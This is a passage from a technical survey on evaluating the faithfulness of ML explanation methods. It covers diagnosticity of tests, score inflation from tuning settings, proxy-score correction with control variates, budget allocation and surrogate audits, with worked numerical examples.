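Infidelity did worse than chance on shuffled explanations. The researchers attribute this to the score depending largely on the sizes of the effects, which shuffling leaves unchanged. They used small random changes to the input, so the result may not apply to versions of infidelity that remove whole features. Sparseness was not meant to measure faithfulness. Noise tends to exaggerate the effects of a few features, which makes an explanation look more concentrated.

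Stassin and colleagues also checked faithfulness tests with three dummy methods, which produced random importance maps, marked edges, or always marked the centre of the image. None of these methods uses the classifier, so all three should rank near the bottom, but no test consistently ranked them there. Even patch removal, whose rankings changed least when the fill-in changed, gave random maps a good rank on one type of network.

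Stassin and colleagues also note that gradient methods, which produce maps of scattered pixels, usually beat other methods on these tests. ROAR favours smooth maps, so a test without retraining could disagree with it because of their opposite biases, even if neither measures a real difference in faithfulness.

Defective tests explain only part of the disagreement. Faithfulness correlation and the induced predictor both detected almost all the damaged explanations, but the correlation between the two tests within a combination averaged only 0.452.

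### Diagnosticity

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, proposed a single number for how well a test recognises faithful explanations. They began with a similar puzzle. For one sentence from a film review, one test ranked LIME's explanation best of four and another ranked it worst. The *diagnosticity* of a test is

D = P( the test ranks u above v, given that u is more faithful than v )

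Nobody knows for certain which of two explanations is more faithful. Chan and colleagues therefore took one explanation, u, from a real explanation method and gave the other, v, random importance scores. If the random explanation is more faithful in 5% of pairs, the estimate is off by at most 5 percentage points.

The study used 8,000 pairs for each combination of three text datasets and two classifiers, BERT and a smaller convolutional network (CNN). Here, comprehensiveness and sufficiency are averages over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, so each score takes five queries.

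| Test | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Average queries per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87.1 |
| Correlation between importance and output | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87.1 |
| Share of words to remove before the answer changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39.4 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the answer | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

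Comprehensiveness needs about a seventeenth as many queries as monotonicity and has slightly higher diagnosticity, so monotonicity's extra queries bring no benefit here. The single-query test does badly because removing one word rarely changes the answer, so most pairs tie, and a tie counts as a failure.

Even comprehensiveness ranked random scores at least as high as a real explanation in almost a quarter of pairs. This makes it unreliable for judging single explanations, although averaging over many inputs would remove much of the random error. Recognising random scores is also easier than ranking real methods, as is recognising degraded explanations. A test could recognise random scores well and still be biased towards, say, gradient methods over LIME.

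A causal version of diagnosticity would address this by changing the model instead of using random explanations. Suppose an engineer edits the spam filter so that it ignores the link and adds 0.4 for the greeting instead. The correct explanation then changes from one that gives 0.4 to the link to one that gives 0.4 to the greeting, and a good test should reverse its ranking of the two. A test that always ranked the same explanation higher would be right for only one of the two filters, so its diagnosticity would be 50%. With a large network, the hard part is making sure that the edit has the intended effect and no others.

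### Choosing the settings that give the best score

Nobody knows the right choice for some settings in faithfulness tests, such as the step size and the fill-in value. Someone who tries several settings and reports only the best result will get an inflated score. Wickstrøm and colleagues measured this effect using three step sizes, three fill-in values, and importance scores with or without normalisation. All 18 combinations are similar to choices in published work.

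They first picked the best combination for each explanation method separately. The table shows the results of most-relevant-first removal on handwritten digits, where lower is better.

| Method | Usual settings | Best settings for this method |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 25.20 | 7.86 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 6.80 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 8.01 |

Some of the improvement probably comes from the scale of the score, which is an area under a curve. Larger steps leave fewer points on the curve, which seems to reduce the area even if the explanation is no better. But a paper that used the best settings for layer-wise relevance propagation and the usual settings for the other two methods would report 7.86 against 20.23 and 23.94, even though layer-wise relevance propagation comes last when all three use the usual settings.

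Using the same settings for every method prevents this, but the choice of settings can still determine the winner. On a set of chest X-rays, Wickstrøm and colleagues could make any of the three methods come first:

| Settings chosen to favour | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Saliency | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | **43.53** | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Saliency | 25.86 | **19.61** | 19.99 |
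| Kernel SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | **19.55** |

On ImageNet, saliency came first whichever method they tried to favour, so not every ranking is this easy to change.

Choosing the best-scoring settings can give one method a higher score than an equally faithful rival. Suppose each combination of settings shifts a method's score by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of 18 combinations is on average 1.82 standard deviations above the mean, so a developer who tries all 18 gains about 0.09 over a rival with fixed settings. The gain would be smaller if similar settings gave similar errors. Scoring more inputs or new ones would not remove it, because the errors come from the settings.

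Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest ranking the methods under every combination of settings and averaging the ranks. Over four datasets, layer-wise relevance propagation averaged 0.29 (0 is the best possible value), Kernel SHAP 0.31 and saliency 0.41. Under the usual settings, saliency had ranked first on three of the four. Averaging takes many more queries, and researchers still have to choose which settings to include, preferably before they see any scores. It also can't remove a bias that all the settings share. For example, the three fill-ins used were two kinds of noise and a blur, all of which can produce images unlike those the models were trained on.

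## Checking a proxy against the reference and correcting it

A small number of reference measurements can correct a large number of proxy scores. To compare two explanation methods, A and B:

1. Score both methods with the proxy on all N inputs.
2. Draw n of these inputs at random, and score both methods on them with the reference as well.
3. Correct the proxy's average by its average error on the n inputs.

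For each input, let r be A's reference score minus B's, and let p be the same gap on the proxy. Then

corrected gap = average of p over N inputs + average of (r − p) over n inputs

On average, the two p terms cancel and leave the reference gap, even when the proxy's bias differs between methods. In the earlier example, A led by 0.02 on the reference, but B led by 0.03 on the proxy. The average of r − p is therefore 0.05, and adding it to the proxy gap of −0.03 gives A's reference lead of 0.02.

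The n inputs must be a random sample. If someone picks short texts because they take fewer queries, the correction measures the proxy's error only on short texts. The proxy's training data must also exclude these inputs, because its errors on them would be unusually small.

### The best weight

The same estimate can be written with a weight λ on the proxy:

corrected gap = average of r over n + λ × (average of p over N − average of p over n)

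A weight of λ = 1 gives the formula above, and λ = 0 ignores the proxy. If A's proxy lead is larger on the n inputs than on the full set, its reference lead on those inputs is probably too large as well, and the bracket reduces it. The bracket is zero on average, so any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate.

Let σ² be the variance of r across inputs, σₚ² the variance of p, and ρ the correlation between them. The best weight is the slope of the line that predicts r from p, λ = ρσ/σₚ. With this weight, r splits into λp, which has variance ρ²σ², and a remainder e, which is uncorrelated with p and has variance (1 − ρ²)σ². Substituting r = λp + e into the estimate leaves λ × (average of p over N) + (average of e over n), so

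variance = σ² [ (1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N ]

With the reference alone, the variance is σ²/n. If N is very large, n corrected measurements are therefore as precise as n/(1 − ρ²) uncorrected ones. For n = 50, that is about 263 uncorrected measurements at a correlation of 0.9 and about 67 at 0.5.

In the earlier example, where σ was 0.20, using the reference alone on 100 inputs gave a 16% risk of ranking B first. Adding the biased proxy's scores on 1,000 inputs, with a correlation of 0.9, reduces the risk to 2.7%.

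The proxy does not need to be accurate. *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (Chaudhuri and Willcox, 2026) makes this point for engineering simulations. A proxy that halved every gap would still have a correlation of 1 with the reference. Even a negative correlation helps, because λ is then negative too.

The number of reference measurements a proxy saves depends on the correlation between gaps across inputs, which can be low even when the proxy ranks methods well on average. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) evaluated question-answering systems with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. The systems' average ROUGE-L scores correlated well with human ratings, but the correlation across one system's individual answers was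 only 0.31. A correlation of 0.31 between gaps would save less than 10% of the reference measurements.

### Origins and uses

Statisticians have long reduced noise in simulations by using control variates, which are quantities that have a known average and are correlated with the quantity being estimated. Survey researchers use a similar method, double sampling, in which they measure one characteristic on a large sample and the characteristic of interest on a smaller one. Kono's *Note on the Double Sampling Method* credits J. Neyman with a theory of it in 1938. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) describes its algebra as classical.

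Chaganty and colleagues brought control variates to the evaluation of text generators. They proved that no other unbiased estimator has a lower worst-case variance, but in practice the method reduced the cost of human ratings by only 7% to 13%. Part of the problem was noise in the ratings themselves. If γ is the variance of this noise divided by the variance of the true scores, one corrected rating is worth

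(1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

uncorrected ones, where ρ is now the correlation with the noise-free score. For ratings of a summary's overall quality, γ was 1, so even a perfect metric would only have halved the number of ratings. Faithfulness references that use random perturbations are noisy too. With γ = 1 and ρ = 0.9, 50 reference measurements would be worth 84 instead of 263.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, with confidence intervals that remain valid however poor the predictions are. It originally used a weight of 1, which can be worse than ignoring the predictions. If r and p have equal variances and N is very large, the estimate's variance is 2(1 − ρ)σ²/n, which exceeds σ²/n, the variance without the predictions, whenever ρ is below 0.5. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and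 Zrnic, 2023) solved this by estimating the best weight from the data.

In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) applied the method to gaps between machine-translation systems, with the same variance formula as above. They took six datasets with full human scores, hid most of the scores, and checked the estimates against the complete data. With a language model as the only judge, intervals that should have contained the true gap 95% of the time did so about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human scores alone. Testing the two systems on different inputs raised the variance of the corrected gap by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset.

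Gao and colleagues also found that the usual significance test can be too lenient when there are few human scores, because the weight and the variance are themselves estimates. A permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the gaps, was more reliable, but it assumes the gaps are distributed symmetrically.

The same correction suits language models used as judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes using a small set of human labels to correct a judge's average bias. For explanations, the closest example is *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which tests neuron descriptions with paid raters. SigLIP first estimates the probability that each image shows the described concept, and the raters' labels then update that estimate. For most budgets, one rater per image worked best with SigLIP's estimates, and two worked best without them. This method saves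 labels, but unlike the corrected estimator, it does not subtract the average error of SigLIP's estimates. Using the corrected estimator to compare explanation methods extends the work on translation systems and judges.

Where two references reverse a ranking, as in Shanklin and colleagues' examples, correcting the same proxy towards each of them would give opposite answers.

### Splitting a budget

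Suppose measuring the gap on one input costs c with the reference and wc with the proxy. At the best split, an extra dollar reduces the variance equally whether it buys reference or proxy measurements:

(1 − ρ²)/(n²c) = ρ²/(N²wc), so N/n = ρ / √( w(1 − ρ²) )

With this split, the variance relative to spending the whole budget on the reference is

( √(1 − ρ²) + ρ√w )²

The proxy is worth using only if this ratio is below 1. The middle columns of the table assume the proxy takes 1% as much compute as the reference. *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018) gives the general solution for several proxies at once.

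| Correlation between gaps | Proxy inputs per reference input | Relative variance | Proxy must cost less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.8 | 0.84 | 7% of the reference |
| 0.7 | 9.8 | 0.61 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 20.6 | 0.28 | 39% |

Fuzzing and simulation, two of the scores for descriptions of internal features, show why cost matters. Their rank correlation over individual descriptions was 0.75, and simulation cost either 5.3 or 28 times as much as fuzzing, depending on how it was run. If the gaps that the two scores measure between description methods correlated equally strongly, fuzzing would reduce the variance by less than 3% at the 5.3-fold cost difference and by about 35% at the 28-fold difference.

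Planning the split requires an estimate of ρ, for instance from a pilot run. If a pilot with 50 inputs gives an estimate of 0.9, the 95% interval runs from about 0.83 to 0.94. Combining the 50 reference measurements with the proxy could then give a result as precise as 160 to 450 reference measurements would give alone.

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) uses a different criterion for an estimator without a tuned weight. A weak rater is not worth using if its mean squared error exceeds a certain fraction of the variance of the strong rater's scores. This criterion would exclude a proxy that overstated every gap by 0.30, because its mean squared error of 0.09 is more than the variance of 0.04 in the running example. The weighted estimator, however, would remove that constant error completely.

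Evaluators may also choose to collect fewer reference labels than would minimise the variance of their estimates. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), that optimum was about 17% of the data, but labelling 5% gave 94% ranking accuracy at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. The optimal share rises with the number of systems compared, because they can all use one calibration of the judge. Explanation methods can share a calibration only if the proxy errs in the same way for all of them.

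### Tests that return one number per dataset

The correction needs many units that the reference can score separately. Removal tests score single inputs and simulation scores single features, but ROAR gives only one accuracy for each method and deletion level on a dataset. Once ROAR's models are trained, testing them on more inputs takes very little compute, so using a proxy to score extra inputs saves almost nothing.

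The unit then has to be the dataset. For example, researchers could run ROAD on 40 datasets and ROAR on a random five of them. But with five pairs of gaps, a measured correlation of 0.9 has a 95% interval from about 0.09 to 0.99. That is too wide for choosing a weight, so it is safer to fix the weight in advance. The result also describes an average over datasets, so it is of limited use to someone who cares about one dataset. That person can use a proxy only to help decide which methods are worth retraining for. The LDS has a similar problem, because all its test inputs share the same retrained models.

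### Elimination in rounds

When there are many methods, most of them may not need an accurate score. If σ is 0.20, showing that a method trails by 0.10 with a 5% risk of error takes 11 inputs, while a gap of 0.02 takes 271. It is therefore efficient to work in rounds:

1. Score every method with the proxy and discard those that are far behind.
2. Score the rest with the reference on a few shared inputs, correct the gaps, and discard the methods that are now clearly worse.
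3. Spend what remains of the budget on the methods that are still close.

This is a version of best-arm identification, the problem of finding the best of several options with as few samples as possible. *Optimal Multi-Fidelity Best-Arm Identification* (2024) studies how to find the best option with the fewest resources when each option has some measurements that take few resources and others that take many.

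The first round can safely discard methods only if the proxy's error has a known limit. *The Multi-fidelity Multi-armed Bandit* (2016) assumes that each option's average on the approximate measurement lies within a known distance ζ of its true average. A method's reference score is then at most its proxy score plus ζ, and the leader's is at least its proxy score minus ζ. So, ignoring sampling error, a method that trails the leader by more than 2ζ on the proxy cannot be the best. If ζ is 0.05, the first round should discard only methods that trail by more than 0.10.

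For most faithfulness proxies, nobody knows ζ. Suppose method D beats the runner-up by 0.03 on the reference, but its proxy score is 0.15 too low relative to the runner-up's. D then trails by 0.12 on the proxy, so the first round discards it. Later rounds don't measure D, so they cannot correct the mistake.

Auditing discarded methods can reveal this. If the correlation is 0.9 and the gaps have equal variances, the proxy's error r − p has a standard deviation of 0.089. Scoring D and the leader with the reference on 20 random inputs then estimates the average error with a standard error of 0.02, which is small enough to detect an error of 0.15 easily. D should return to the comparison, and the margin for discarding methods should be wider.

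If too many methods were discarded to audit them all, the audit should cover a random sample. Checking only the methods that narrowly missed the cut would miss those that the proxy underrates most. If 60 random audits over many comparisons found no wrongly discarded method, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of wrong discards would be about 5%.

### When a surrogate may replace the experiment

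Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, studied audits of surrogates, which are models trained to predict the result of an expensive experiment. Their experiments were on machine-learning model design, where the surrogate scores many candidates and the researcher uses the highest-scoring one.

A surrogate can be accurate on average and still lead to a bad choice. Suppose half of 1,000 candidates have a true value of 1 and half have a true value of 0. The surrogate scores every candidate correctly except one with a true value of 0, which it scores at 1.1. It explains 99.5% of the variance, but selecting the highest-scoring candidate still yields the one it scored wrongly.

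An audit of random candidates would probably miss this error, so Ma and Zhao audit only the surrogate's choices:

1. Draw a pool of 100 candidates and let the surrogate choose one.
2. Run the real experiment on the chosen candidate.
3. Repeat this 120 times, and take the 12th-lowest result as a floor.

With 95% confidence, at most 20% of future choices will fall below the floor. If more than 20% did, then on average more than 24 of the 120 audited choices would have fallen below it. At most 11 did, because the floor is the 12th-lowest result, and the chance of so few is well under 5%. The guarantee holds even for a poor surrogate, but the floor will be low.

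Ma and Zhao tested this on a benchmark of 15,625 neural networks with known accuracies. For all 12 surrogates they audited, 3% to 10% of choices fell below the floor, within the 20% limit. Finding networks in the top 1% took 25 times fewer real evaluations with audited surrogates than with random search. Counting the audit and the surrogate's training data, a campaign that needed 100 such networks took 14 times fewer evaluations.

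The approval applies only to one trained surrogate and one source of candidates. Retraining can change which candidates a surrogate overrates. Ma and Zhao trained two surrogates with the same recipe for the same task, and both substantially overrated about 25% of random candidates. When each surrogate was used to choose from pools of 1,000, one never picked an overrated candidate and the other always did. Checking a surrogate against its own predictions is not enough to renew the approval, because those predictions contain the same errors.

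Changes in the data can also invalidate the floor. When Ma and Zhao mixed more weak networks into the pools, the share of choices below the old floor rose, reaching 27% in the worst case. They recommend a new audit after any change, because in practice nobody knows exactly how much the data has changed. Another 120 evaluations restored the guarantee in all 48 of their tests with altered pools, and in all 24 tests with a change to the dataset that determined a network's accuracy.

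Researchers could extend the audit to explanations, which Ma and Zhao did not test. Suppose a language model writes 100 candidate descriptions for each internal feature, and fuzzing selects one. Researchers could run simulation on the selected descriptions of 120 random features and use the 12th-lowest score as the floor. They would have to repeat the audit if they changed the description writer, the scorer or the texts, or retrained the model being explained. Simulation scores are noisy. If their random error were roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.10, Ma and Zhao's version of the audit for noisy experiments would lower the floor by 0.24 and raise the 20% limit to 25%.

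Most comparisons of explanation methods involve a short, fixed list, for which the audit is less useful. Ma and Zhao prove that certifying the best option on a fixed list requires reference evidence for every option, unless the options share some known structure. Discarding methods based on the proxy alone therefore cannot guarantee that the winner is the best. The corrected estimator is compatible with this result because it reduces the number of reference measurements each method needs, but never to zero.

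### Three methods on a fixed budget

Suppose researchers want to compare methods A, B and C with a removal test on a large language model. Scoring one method on one input costs $1 with the large model and $0.01 with a small one, and the budget is $300. The gaps have a standard deviation of 0.20 on both models and a correlation of 0.9, so the best weight is 0.9.

They first score all three methods on 1,000 inputs with the small model, for $30, and then on 50 random inputs with the large model, for $150.

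| Average score (higher is better) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, all 1,000 inputs | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Small model, the 50 inputs | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Large model, the 50 inputs | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Corrected | 0.631 | 0.610 | 0.502 |

A's corrected score is 0.64 + 0.9 × (0.55 − 0.56) = 0.631. The corrected gaps have a standard error of 0.014, so C is clearly behind, but A's lead of 0.021 over B is uncertain. The remaining $120 pays for scoring A and B on 60 more inputs with the large model, which reduces the standard error to 0.010.

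The next table compares this plan with other ways of spending the $300. It assumes that A's true lead over B is 0.02, that B leads A by 0.05 on the small model, and that C is far enough behind to be dropped safely.

| Plan | Reference inputs for A and B | Chance of ranking B above A |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only, 10,000 inputs | 0 | Practically 100% |
| Large model only, equal split | 100 | 16% |
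| Large model only, C dropped after 50 inputs | 125 | 13% |
| Correction, equal split | 90 | 3.2% |
| Correction, C dropped after 50 inputs | 110 | 2.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from the correction, since only one method drops out early. The budget rule gives a ratio of about 20 proxy inputs per reference input, but this plan has only 9. Spending $20 of the last $120 on another 1,000 small-model inputs for A and B would reduce the risk to 1.9%. If the correlation were 0.5 instead of 0.9, the risk under the original plan would be 12%, barely below the 13% from using the large model alone.
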